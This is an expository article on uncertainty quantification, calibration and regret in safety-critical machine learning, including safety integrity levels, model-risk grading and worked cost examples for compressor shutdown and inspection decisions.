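# Uncertainty and Assurance for Machine Learning in High-Regret, Safety-Critical Applications

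## Background on predictions, errors and regret

In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit recorded examples. Engineers and doctors use such models to forecast equipment faults, recognise obstacles in front of a vehicle and estimate a patient's risk of disease. Many of these uses are in safety-critical systems, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as systems whose failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. In these systems, a wrong prediction does damage only through the action that a person or a device takes because of it.

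### From measurement to control action

*Predicting machine failures from multivariate time series* (Pinciroli Vago, Forbicini and Fraternali, 2024) trains models to predict pressurisation failures in a nitrogen generator, a machine that separates nitrogen from compressed air. The data are two months of air pressure, nitrogen pressure and oxygen concentration readings from one such machine. Each model uses the last 10 to 30 minutes of readings to predict whether a failure will occur in a coming window, which is between half an hour and five hours long. Suppose such a model, running in a plant, predicts a failure within the hour. An operator, or an automatic trip wired to the model, must then either shut the generator down or leave it running.

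The sensors supply a measurement, and the model turns it into a prediction. A person or a fixed rule then uses the prediction to make a decision. The decision leads to a control action, which is a command that changes the state of a physical system or a patient's treatment. The decision also depends on facts outside the model's inputs, such as how long a shutdown takes and what the plant loses by it.

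Prediction quality also depends on how far ahead the model must predict. Pinciroli Vago and colleagues set their shortest window at the least time an operator would need to prevent an unrecoverable failure, and longer windows generally made the predictions worse. They scored models with macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, and macro F1 averages it with the same score for the "no failure" label. For a refrigerator that stores blood, the best score fell from 0.835 with a half-hour window to 0.665 with a one-hour window. For the nitrogen generator, it fell only from 0.931 to 0.904, because that machine's failures follow a simple, repetitive pattern.

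### Point predictions and predictive distributions

A point prediction is a single value or label with no statement of uncertainty, such as "the generator will fail within the hour". A predictive distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as an 8% chance that the generator will fail within the hour and a 92% chance that it will not.

The label discards information that the decision may need. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks for disease in retinal scans. A patient with a 0.1% chance of disease and a patient with a 30% chance both get the label "healthy", yet a doctor would probably order further tests only for the second. In maintenance, the outcome is often a component's remaining lifetime, so the distribution covers all possible remaining lifetimes. *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) describes a set-up in which a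 model produces such a distribution at every decision time and the replacement policy takes the full distribution as input.

How uncertain a distribution is depends partly on what its user will do with it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker still expects after choosing the best action under the model's probabilities. For example, if the task is to predict a single number and the loss is squared error, the best prediction is the mean and the remaining expected loss is the variance. Other loss functions lead to other measures, so two users of the same forecast can disagree about how uncertain it is and both be right.

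### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) comes from noise or chance and remains however much training data there is. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to the distinction and links interest in it to practical applications and their safety requirements.

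The data behind *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) include a clear example of aleatoric uncertainty. Of 10,000 machines, 19 are labelled "random failure", an event with a 0.1% chance regardless of the sensor readings. The benchmark excludes these failures from its prediction target, which is fair for comparing models. But they still occur in a plant, and a model that predicted all the other failures perfectly would give no warning of them. The wrapping machine that Pinciroli Vago and colleagues also studied illustrates epistemic uncertainty. It produced 13 usable alarms in a year, which are unlikely to cover the ways such a machine can break down.

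The most widely used formula for the split starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

total uncertainty = aleatoric part + epistemic part

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction averaged over all the models that are plausible given the data. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of those models' individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two. Suppose two models are equally plausible. If both give a 50% chance of failure, their predictions are the same, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the averaged prediction is still 50%, but all the uncertainty is epistemic, because finding out which model is right would remove it.

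Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers read too much into this formula. With finite data, its epistemic term only estimates how far the uncertainty would fall if more data kept arriving, and the estimate can be badly off. They also find that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model and the measurements. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss counts as chance only until someone measures the coin's full physical state. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce noise that looked irreducible. Conversely, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is purely a lack of knowledge and yet survives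 any quantity of data from normal use, although a single observation of a different type removes it. For example, suppose an installer fitted one of two valves that behave identically below a certain pressure. An engineer could not identify the valve from years of logs recorded below that pressure, but could do so by looking inside once. For a plant engineer, the name of the uncertainty therefore matters less than what would reduce it, which may be more of the same records, a new sensor, an inspection, or nothing.

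### Calibration

A predictive distribution is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the hours to which a model gives a 20% chance of failure, for example, the machine should fail in 20%. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines a model as calibrated if, for every value v it outputs, the outcome occurs in a fraction v of the cases that receive that value. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes one weaker version, which requires only that the average prediction equal the overall event rate. A model can pass this test even if its high and low probabilities are all wrong.

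Calibration matters because it lets a decision-maker apply a rule to the stated probabilities as if they were the true ones. Gopalan and Hu show this with a rain forecast. Someone who would carry an umbrella whenever the true chance of rain is at least 10% should use the same cut-off with a calibrated forecast, even if that forecast is far from the best possible.

A model can be accurate, or rank cases well, without being well calibrated. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods that correct a model's probabilities after training, notes that even highly accurate models often produce unreliable probabilities. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of clinical models, reflects how often sicker patients get higher scores than healthier ones. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) explains that a model can do well on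 this measure while its stated risks do not match the observed rates, which is a problem if a clinician treats everyone above a set risk.

A model that predicts the average failure rate every hour is perfectly calibrated, but an operator cannot use it to tell whether the current hour is riskier than any other. Calibration is also guaranteed only on average over the whole population. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated overall but miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the total.

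### Regret

Regret measures what a wrong action costs. Write a for the action taken, s for the true state of the world and L(a, s) for the loss, meaning whatever that action costs in that state, in money, injury or time. Then

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min over a′ of L(a′, s)

where a′ ranges over the available actions. Regret is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action available, judged once the true state is known. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, trace the idea to a 1951 book review by Savage.

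The possible actions for the generator are "run" and "stop", and its possible states are "sound" and "about to fail". Stopping a failing generator has zero regret, despite the lost production, if the breakdown would have cost more. If a sound generator is stopped, the regret is the cost of the needless downtime. If a failing generator is left running, the regret is the cost of the breakdown minus the cost of the stop that would have prevented it. These costs vary widely. *Risk or Replace* (2026) puts the cost of equipment failure at roughly $36,000 an hour in fast-moving consumer goods and $2.3 million an hour in the automotive sector, and adds that firms often replace parts that still work.

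The comparison covers only the actions on the menu, and *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) makes this dependence on the menu explicit in its notation. If the generator could also run at half load, and doing so would have prevented the failure at a lower cost than a full stop, stopping would carry some regret after all.

The decision-maker does not know the state s when choosing an action. If the probabilities of the states are available, they can be used to weight the regrets. The action with the lowest expected regret also has the lowest expected loss, since the subtracted term is the same for every action. Minimax regret needs no probabilities and selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns against confusing this rule with a focus on the worst outcome, because minimax regret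 compares each outcome with the best that anyone could have achieved in the same state. A large regret does not prove that the decision was bad. For example, running a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of failure may be the right choice on the evidence, even if the machine then breaks down.

"Regret" is also used in online learning, where cumulative regret is the total excess loss of a learning procedure over many rounds, compared with a benchmark such as the best fixed choice in hindsight. R(a, s), by contrast, concerns one action in one state. Two recent papers use the word for the arbitrariness of individual predictions. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts mistakes that nobody could foresee because the training labels contained errors. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) measures how much one person's predicted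 probability would vary if chance had produced different training labels.

### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose the generator is about to fail in 10 of 1,000 hours of operation. Model A never predicts a failure, so it misses all 10. Model B predicts all 10 but also raises 10 false alarms. Both models are correct in 990 hours, or 99% of the time, but acting on model A's predictions leads to ten breakdowns, while acting on model B's leads to ten needless stops.

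Accuracy weights both types of error equally, but regret depends on the loss from each. For each type of error, *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) writes the expected regret of a treatment rule as the probability of the error times the resulting loss. Pinciroli Vago and colleagues call accuracy inappropriate for failure prediction because failures are rare. Their macro F1 score does distinguish the two models, at about 0.50 for A and 0.83 for B, but its formula sets the relative weight of missed failures and false alarms without regard to the plant's costs.

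Models with the same accuracy can also differ in whether their probabilities show where errors are likely. Suppose model A gives a 1% chance of failure in every hour. Model C gives a 40% chance to 25 of the hours, including the 10 that end in failure, and almost zero to the rest. If the label "failure" requires a probability above 50%, neither model ever predicts failure, and both are again 99% accurate. Both are also calibrated. Yet with model C an operator could catch every failure by inspecting the machine in those 25 hours, while model A gives no basis for choosing which hours to inspect.

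Sometimes no signal shows which predictions are wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues describe screening for a disease that affects 10% of patients, with a test that misses 10% of those who have it. Only 1% of the results are wrong, but any negative result may be one of them. They call this a "lottery of mistakes", in which average performance is good but nobody can tell which individuals the test fails.

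A model's average performance in testing may differ from its average performance in use. Dominitz and Manski criticise ranking models by their accuracy on held-out data, because a test set is a single sample and the model may later be applied to a different population. They would evaluate a prediction method by its maximum regret over all the populations the evaluator considers possible. This is a more honest evaluation but a harder one, because the evaluator must specify those populations and, as they concede, the computation is often demanding.

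Good average performance also falls short of the standards of safety engineering. The National Academies contrast an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The two rates are not exactly comparable, since one counts mislabelled images and the other counts failed subsystems. The National Academies nevertheless judge the gap far too wide for statistical learning alone to close, and conclude that designers must plan for substantial uncertainty in a model's outputs.

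### Advice and control

A model gives advice when its output goes to a person who then chooses the control action. It has direct control when its output becomes a command without anyone approving it. For example, the same failure probability can appear on an operator's screen or drive a relay that cuts the power. The practical difference is that a model's command takes effect even if the person does nothing, while its advice changes what the machine does only if the person acts on it.

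Supervision is a form of control, although it keeps a person involved. The National Academies review the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation. At Level 2, the vehicle steers and changes speed by itself under specific conditions while the driver stays engaged. The driver has to notice an error and correct it in time, while the vehicle is already acting on the model's output. At Level 3, the driver may disengage but must take over on request. At Level 4, the vehicle needs no human intervention within a predefined domain.

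Having a system advise an operator is not always safer than letting it act. If the generator is about to fail and the operator misses the warning, continuing as before is the serious mistake. The National Academies note that people in charge of a system can lose track of its state and miss signs of danger, and Nagaraj and colleagues point to physicians who rely on predictions that may be wrong. An operator who follows every alarm without checking has in effect handed control to the system. If the handover is deliberate, designers have to decide in advance what the system does when its prediction is uncertain. For example, the National Academies say that a car that encounters an object it cannot identify should slow down or leave more room.

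## What makes an application high-regret

An application is high-regret if a wrong prediction can lead to an action that causes very large or irreversible regret. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California describes many of its uses of machine learning as "high regret", meaning that faulty decisions can risk human safety or incur significant costs. This is the laboratory's usage rather than a term defined in a standard.

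The US Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, tends to write "high-consequence" instead. At its 2021 and 2022 roundtables, it named support for "high consequence decisions" as one of its challenges for AI. The mathematics chapter of *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, its 2023 report on a series of workshops, uses the same adjective. The report's chapter on predicting and controlling complex engineered systems, which covers power grids, turbines and fusion reactors, does not use "high-regret" either. It describes the worrying cases as low-probability, high-impact events.

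"High-regret", "high-consequence" and "safety-critical" describe nearly the same applications, but LLNL's definition of high-regret includes decisions where only money is at stake. Regret also includes only the loss that a better action would have avoided. If a storm will flood an empty harbour whatever anyone does, the consequence is large but no decision about the harbour carries much regret. George and colleagues use "high regret" in an unrelated sense, for data points whose predictions are arbitrary, so even a film recommendation could qualify.

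### Properties that raise regret

The most obvious property of a high-regret application is the severity of the harm a failure could cause. The National Academies give a nuclear reactor meltdown as an example of a rare but potentially catastrophic harm. Regret can also be very large when nobody is hurt. Tokamaks are fusion reactors that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields. A disruption, in which the plasma suddenly escapes control, can damage the machine, and the largest tokamak, the international ITER project, costs about $25 billion. The U.S. Department of Energy therefore wants models that predict disruptions early enough to avoid or soften them.

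A loss also stays large if no later action can reduce it. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) discusses surgical robots, which turn a surgeon's hand movements into movements of small instruments inside the patient. When something goes wrong, the team can restart the system, switch to non-robotic techniques or reschedule the operation. These options limit further harm, but none restores tissue the robot has already cut.

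A missed flood can kill people, while a needless evacuation loses a town a night's sleep and some trust in the next warning. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) builds this kind of asymmetry into its definition of calibration. Of the events that a model predicts to be safe with probability p, at least a fraction p must turn out safe, so the model may understate safety but not overstate it. Similarly, the model may list both safe and unsafe states as possible when the true state is safe, but it must never list only safe states when the true state is unsafe. A flood model could pass this second test by never ruling out a flood, so someone still has to check how often it raises false alarms.

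In some applications, the harm from a false alarm is closer to the harm from a missed danger. Grid operators must keep generation and demand in balance at all times, so a false alarm that shuts down a large power station can cause problems well beyond the station.

Driving leaves little time to correct an error. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a person can examine a doubtful prediction only if the application allows enough time. When a system must act within milliseconds, the remaining options resemble a train's dead man's switch, which stops operations in a reasonable manner. Varshney and Alemzadeh cite a fatal collision in which a car on autopilot failed to brake for a tall, white truck that stood across the road under a bright sky.

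In a power grid, one error can repeat across many components. The Department of Energy envisions a future grid that adjusts demand through millions of autonomous AI components, in everything from household appliances to distribution networks. A human operator's mistake usually stays at one site, but a flaw in a model that runs in every appliance could affect all of them within the same minute.

The National Academies say that traffic lights could require only the lowest of four safety grades, while fly-by-wire flight controls, in which computers relay the pilot's commands, would need the highest. Part of the reason is plausibly that drivers can still look and brake when a traffic light fails, whereas a pilot whose flight computers have all failed may have no other way to move the control surfaces. Extra safeguards help only if they are independent, since two monitors that read the same sensor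 will both fail if it breaks.

Finally, data may be scarce on the events that matter most. Gas turbines occasionally suffer combustion instabilities, such as flashback, in which the flame travels back towards the fuel supply. The Department of Energy warns that these can cause catastrophic failure and that hydrogen and other low-carbon fuels add to the risk. A plant that switches to one of these fuels therefore needs more examples of flashback just as its old records become less relevant. A paper co-written by Martindale of Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a similar problem in nuclear safeguards and arms control. Developers normally validate a model on a random sample of the available data, but in these fields the data are sparse, the events are rare and much of the uncertainty is not random.

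Scarce data does not make any single error more costly. It leaves the operator unable to say how often the costly errors will happen.

### Harm and epistemic uncertainty

Varshney and Alemzadeh treat this ignorance as half of the safety problem, building on a definition that Möller and colleagues proposed for engineering in general. Every outcome has a cost, and an unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. If the probabilities are not fully known, there is also epistemic uncertainty. Safety means minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms, while for unwanted outcomes below the threshold it is enough to minimise risk.

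Standard training addresses only the first half, because it looks for the model with the lowest average loss on recorded examples. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe several ways in which this can leave harm in place:

- The examples may come from a different distribution from the cases the model will meet, and nobody may know how the two differ.
- Rare situations may be missing from the data, in which case the model's output there depends on assumptions built into its form.
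- The loss function usually measures the distance between predicted and true values, which may have little to do with injury or death.
- A long-run average offers little protection to someone who will use the model only a few times.

Suppose that 1% of a model's predictions lead to serious harm and that a clinic uses it on 20 patients. The expected number of harmed patients is 0.2, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In that case, at least 5% of the clinic's patients are harmed, five times the average rate.

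One of their remedies borrows the engineer's safety margin, the gap between the load a structure can bear and the load it was built for. Write θ for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use, Risk(h, θ) for the expected loss of model h under those conditions, and Risk*(θ) for the expected loss of the best model for them. The designer then chooses h to minimise

max over θ of [Risk(h, θ) − Risk*(θ)]

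This is minimax regret applied to the choice of a model, much like Dominitz and Manski's proposal for evaluating prediction methods. Both require someone to list the conditions in advance, but harm often comes from conditions that nobody expected.

Varshney and Alemzadeh then sort applications into three classes. Cyber-physical systems join computation to physical machinery, as in surgical robots, self-driving cars and the power grid. Decision sciences help people make important decisions about matters such as medical treatment, parole or loans. Data products automate information services such as advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering. In the first two classes, errors can do serious harm and the data often cover the possible situations poorly. But data products typically have billions of training examples, their developers can test them on millions of clicks, and a badly chosen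 advertisement does little immediate damage.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) drew an earlier, simpler distinction between "Type A" applications, which support consequential decisions, and "Type B" applications, which are low in consequence and large in scale. Varshney concedes that there is no prior reason for high stakes and high uncertainty to go together, but argues that in practice they do. His evidence is a handful of examples, and others break the pattern. A new online shop's recommender has low stakes but almost no data, while a carmaker's obstacle detector has high stakes but a huge amount of data, though little on the strangest obstacles. Stakes and uncertainty therefore need separate assessments, even if they often rise together.

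### Whether a low-stakes model can become high-regret

Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude harm that is both delayed and hypothetical. For example, they do not count it as a safety issue when an algorithm shows someone an advertisement for a lower-paying job, though this might reduce that person's quality of life later. The exclusion is sensible, since almost any prediction could contribute to some eventual harm, but it makes a model's classification depend on how people currently use its output.

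A low-consequence application can quickly become high-regret when it is reused in a new setting. Varshney lists speech transcription among the low-consequence applications, but if a hospital uses the same transcriber to record spoken drug orders and it mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty", the patient may get more than three times the intended dose, and the harm would be real and immediate. A spam filter also becomes high-regret if a plant starts sending its equipment alarms by email, because the filter could block an alarm.

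A model built for consumer use may come without the evidence that a high-regret application needs. The Department of Energy notes that many consumer services, such as voice commands and face recognition in photo libraries, do not need uncertainty estimates, formal validation or explanations. Their developers had little reason to produce these, so a hospital that adopted one of their models would have to produce them itself.

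It is less clear whether scale makes an application high-regret. Varshney and Alemzadeh assign losses to sets of events as well as single events, so many small losses could add up to a harm. But they also find scale reassuring, because performance over millions of cases is predictable. Which view applies depends on whether the errors are independent.

Suppose a model controls a million electric water heaters, each drawing 3 kilowatts, and each heater has a 1% chance of being on by mistake at a given moment. Each mistake costs a household pennies. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 heaters are on by mistake, drawing 30 megawatts. The standard deviation is about 0.3 megawatts, so the grid operator can plan for this load. If instead a faulty price signal shared by all the heaters causes the errors, there is no extra load 99% of the time, but 1% of the time there are 3,000 extra megawatts,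 roughly the output of three large power stations. The average extra load is 30 megawatts in both cases, and testing one heater at a time would not distinguish them.

A low-stakes model can become high-regret if it is reused and a more serious decision comes to depend on its output. It can also become high-regret when it is used at scale, if its errors coincide and affect something everyone shares, such as the power grid.

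### Hazard analysis and safety integrity levels

Formal methods for grading an application start with the hazards of the whole system. In the National Academies' account, engineers first try to identify every harm the system could cause. They estimate the severity and probability of each harm, combine the two into a risk, and compare it with the tolerable risk, which is the level society accepts in the given context. If the risk is too high, they change the design or add safeguards, divide the required reduction among the subsystems, and assess the remaining risk.

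The demand for a complete list of harms is hard to meet. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible to list all the outcomes of a typical cyber-physical system, let alone quantify the harm from each. They suggest learning from past incidents instead. Alemzadeh and colleagues did this for surgical robots, using 14 years of adverse-event reports held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to study the causes and severity of incidents and how surgical teams responded. This is a good way to find known hazards, but a new design may fail in ways that no report describes.

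Tolerable risk is a social judgement as much as a technical one. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aviation. The National Academies add that even the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial and military service.

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, expresses the required risk reduction as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each SIL applies to a particular safety function, such as cutting the fuel if flashback begins, and limits how often that function may fail dangerously. The limit is a probability of failure per demand if the function has to act no more than about once a year, and a failure rate per hour if it acts more often or continuously.

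| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose flashback would wreck a gas turbine once every 10 years without safeguards, and the tolerable rate is once every 5,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail in at most (1/5,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.002 of demands, which falls in SIL 2. If an independent safeguard catches nine out of ten of the flashbacks that the shutdown function misses, the limit rises to 0.02, and SIL 1 is enough.

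These levels cover only dangerous failures. A safety function that needlessly stopped the turbine every day could still meet its SIL, so the plant's operators have to account for the regret of false alarms separately.

The scheme also fits machine learning awkwardly. Its failure probabilities suit hardware that breaks at random, and for software the standard mainly prescribes development methods that get stricter with each level. A trained model can run as designed, on sound hardware, and still give a wrong output in a situation that was missing from its data. The National Academies point to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for cases where a system works as intended but the situation exceeds its capabilities. The numerical target is still useful for stating what the plant needs, but showing that a model meets it takes a great deal of testing.

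### Model influence and decision consequence

A SIL applies to a function that acts, but many models only contribute to a decision that also rests on other evidence. "Model risk" is a more natural grade for these models. It comes from V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computational models of medical devices. An assessor first states the question the decision-maker has to answer and the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering it. The assessor then judges model influence, the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, the severity of the outcome if the decision is wrong. Together, these determine the model risk, and a higher model risk calls for stronger evidence that the model is credible.

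The FDA took the same approach in its January 2025 draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions about drugs. For example, a model might predict which patients in a drug trial can safely go home after a dose. A patient wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction far from help, so the decision consequence is high. The model's influence is also high if it alone decides who goes home, but low if every patient stays overnight anyway and the model only sets the order of the evening checks.

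Assessors usually rate both factors in words such as "low" or "high", so two careful assessors may disagree. Influence is especially easy to underrate because operators may defer to a model that the manual describes as advisory.

### One model in two uses

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists possible uses of machine learning in transport, from autonomous cars, trains and aircraft to failure prediction, and suggests that failure prediction may make systems safer. Whether failure prediction is a lower-regret use than autonomy depends on what happens after the prediction.

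A model that predicts flashback in the gas turbine described above could be used in two ways. In the first, the model advises the maintenance planner, and a conventional trip with no machine learning still cuts the fuel if flashback begins. In the second, the model replaces that trip. Suppose that a wrecked turbine costs $20 million, an unplanned shutdown $200,000, and an early inspection that finds and fixes the fault $5,000.

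| | Maintenance adviser | Automatic shutdown trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of a false alarm | $5,000 (needless inspection) | $200,000 (needless shutdown) |
| Regret of a miss | $195,000 (shutdown instead of early repair) | $19.8 million (wrecked turbine instead of shutdown) |
| Model influence | Low to medium: the planner has other evidence | High: nothing else decides |
| Decision consequence | Medium, as long as the trip works | High |
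| Limit on failures per demand | None for the model; 0.002 for the trip | 0.002 for the model (SIL 2) |

The model's parameters, accuracy and calibration are the same in both columns, but a miss carries about a hundred times as much regret when the model is the trigger. Regret is therefore a property of the model's use rather than of the model, and the required evidence changes with that use. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) likewise concludes that systems meant for safety-critical environments need substantially stronger evidence of robustness, reliability and performance under uncertainty.

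The adviser's column is mild only if the plant keeps its other safeguards, such as routine inspections. Suppose the planner comes to trust the model's "healthy" reports and postpones those inspections, so that flashback begins once in 5 years instead of once in 10. The limit on the trip's failures then drops from 0.002 of demands to 0.001, and a trip that only just met the old limit is no longer good enough. Relying on the model has weakened the plant's protection, even though the model never controlled the fuel valve.

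Some projects plan to move a model from one column to the other. The Department of Energy proposes a power-grid pilot that would start with advisory information only, then gradually move to operational decisions and finally to control actions. It also wants to go from predicting disruptions in tokamaks to actively controlling the plasma. The department holds that engineers can validate a digital twin, a computational model kept up to date with measurements from a physical system, only for its intended application. By that standard, a good record in an advisory role does not qualify a model to take control. The operators would have to repeat the hazard analysis and regrade the model at each stage, because each stage removes a person or a safeguard that the previous grade relied on.

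## How an uncertainty estimate changes a decision

An uncertainty estimate is useful to a decision-maker only if some value of it would lead to a different action. Suppose a chemical plant depends on one compressor. Every hour, a model estimates the probability p that the compressor will fail within the hour if it keeps running, and the operators use p to decide whether to shut it down. Shutting it down costs $50,000 and prevents the failure, which would otherwise cost $10 million.

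### The shutdown threshold

If the operators keep the compressor running, their expected loss is p × $10 million. If they shut it down, they lose $50,000 whatever the value of p. Shutting down is therefore cheaper when

p × 10,000,000 > 50,000, or p > 0.005

The threshold is 0.5%. If the probability were 40% and the operators saw only the more likely label, "sound", they would keep running, with an expected loss of $4 million.

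The regrets lead to the same threshold:

| | Compressor is sound | Compressor is about to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | $50,000 | $0 |
| Keep running | $0 | $9.95 million |

The regret from one missed failure is \$10 million minus the \$50,000 cost of a shutdown, which equals the regret from 199 needless shutdowns. When the probability of failure is 0.5%, the compressor is 199 times as likely to be sound as it is to be about to fail, so shutting it down and leaving it running have the same expected regret.

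The threshold depends on the costs as well as the machine. During a week when a delivery deadline raises the cost of a shutdown to $200,000, the threshold rises to 2%, even though the compressor and the model have not changed. So someone at the plant has to keep the costs up to date.

A low threshold also means that most shutdowns will look like mistakes afterwards, even though each was the right choice on the evidence. If operators stop the compressor whenever a calibrated model gives a 1% chance of failure, 99 out of 100 shutdowns will turn out to have been needless.

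### The price of overconfidence

Now suppose the model estimates a 0.2% chance of failure, but the compressor fails in 1% of the hours with this estimate. The operators expect to lose $20,000 by running it and $50,000 by shutting it down, so they keep it running. Their true expected loss from running it is $100,000, so the model's overconfidence costs the plant an average of $50,000 each time.

An error in the probability, whatever its size, affects the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. If the model reports 10% when the true figure is 50%, the error is large but makes no difference, because the operators shut the compressor down either way. A calibration score averaged over all probabilities can therefore look good even if the model is badly wrong around 0.5%, where accuracy matters most for the decision.

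Overestimating the risk is cheaper. If the model's estimate is 1% when the true figure is 0.2%, the operators pay $50,000 for a shutdown when running would have cost an expected $20,000. Excess caution wastes at most $50,000 in an hour, compared with up to $9.95 million for overconfidence.

### When an inspection pays

So far the operators have had only two options. Suppose they can also order an inspection, which costs $5,000 and shows at once, without error, whether the compressor is about to fail. They then shut it down only if it is. Their expected loss is

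5,000 + 50,000p

The expected cost of inspecting is lower than the expected loss from running, $10,000,000p, when p is above 5,000 ÷ 9,950,000, or about 0.05%. It is lower than the $50,000 cost of a shutdown when p is below 45,000 ÷ 50,000, or 90%. Inspecting is therefore the cheapest option when p is between about 0.05% and 90%. Below that range, a failure is too unlikely to justify the cost of inspecting, and above it, the operators will almost certainly have to shut down anyway.

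The value of information is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss, before anyone pays for it. For this inspection, it is

min(9,950,000p, 50,000(1 − p))

The first term is the expected regret of running, and the second is the expected regret of shutting down. Perfect information removes the expected regret that would remain under the better option. At p = 0.2%, it is worth $19,900, so the operators gain $14,900 after paying the inspector. At p = 0.01%, it is worth only $995, less than the inspector's fee, so they should not buy it.

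The value peaks at $49,750 when p is 0.5%. When p is 50%, where entropy is highest, the value is about half that. A plant that sent its inspectors to the cases with the highest entropy would often miss the cases where inspection is most valuable.

The inspection also makes overconfidence less expensive. If the model's estimate is 0.2% and the true probability is 1%, the operators order an inspection, as they would if they knew the true figure. Their expected loss is $5,500 instead of $100,000. They would skip the inspection and face the $100,000 expected loss only if the model's estimate were below 0.05%.

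### Abstention and the reject rule

When the inspection takes over the decision, the model has abstained. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces the theory of abstention to work by Chow, who in 1970 formalised the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. In the simplest version of Chow's reject rule, a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs d. If the most likely label has probability q, answering has an expected cost of 1 − q. The model should therefore abstain when

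1 − q > d, or q < 1 − d

If an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, the model should answer only when the estimated probability that its answer is correct is at least 90%.

This version treats all errors alike, which would be seriously wrong for the compressor. At p = 9%, the model assigns a 91% probability that the compressor is sound, so the rule would let it run at an expected loss of $900,000. With unequal costs, the model should abstain when the expected regret of its best action exceeds the cost of abstaining. For the compressor, this again means abstaining when p is between 0.05% and 90%.

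Abstentions may also become harder to handle as they become more frequent. If the plant has one inspector and the model's abstentions trigger inspections all day, the next inspection may have to wait. The operators should then prioritize the hours when an inspection is most valuable.

### Imperfect and slow inspections

Real inspections make mistakes. Suppose this one misses 10% of failing compressors and wrongly condemns 5% of sound ones, and that the operators always follow its result. Their expected loss becomes

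5,000 + p(0.9 × 50,000 + 0.1 × 10,000,000) + (1 − p)(0.05 × 50,000)

which simplifies to 7,500 + 1,042,500p. The inspection now pays only between about 0.08% and 4.1%. The lower limit barely moves, but the upper limit falls from 90% to 4.1% because a missed failure is so expensive. At p = 10%, even a clean result would leave a 1.2% chance of failure. That is still above the shutdown threshold, so the operators would have to stop the compressor whatever the inspector found, and the inspection would be worth nothing.

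Delay has a similar effect. If the inspection is perfect but a fifth of impending failures happen before the result arrives, the expected loss is 5,000 + 2,040,000p, and the inspection is worth its cost only when p is between about 0.06% and 2.2%. If every failure happened before the result arrived, the inspection would never be worth its cost. The operators could stop the compressor while they wait, but they would then pay for the shutdown that the inspection was meant to avoid.

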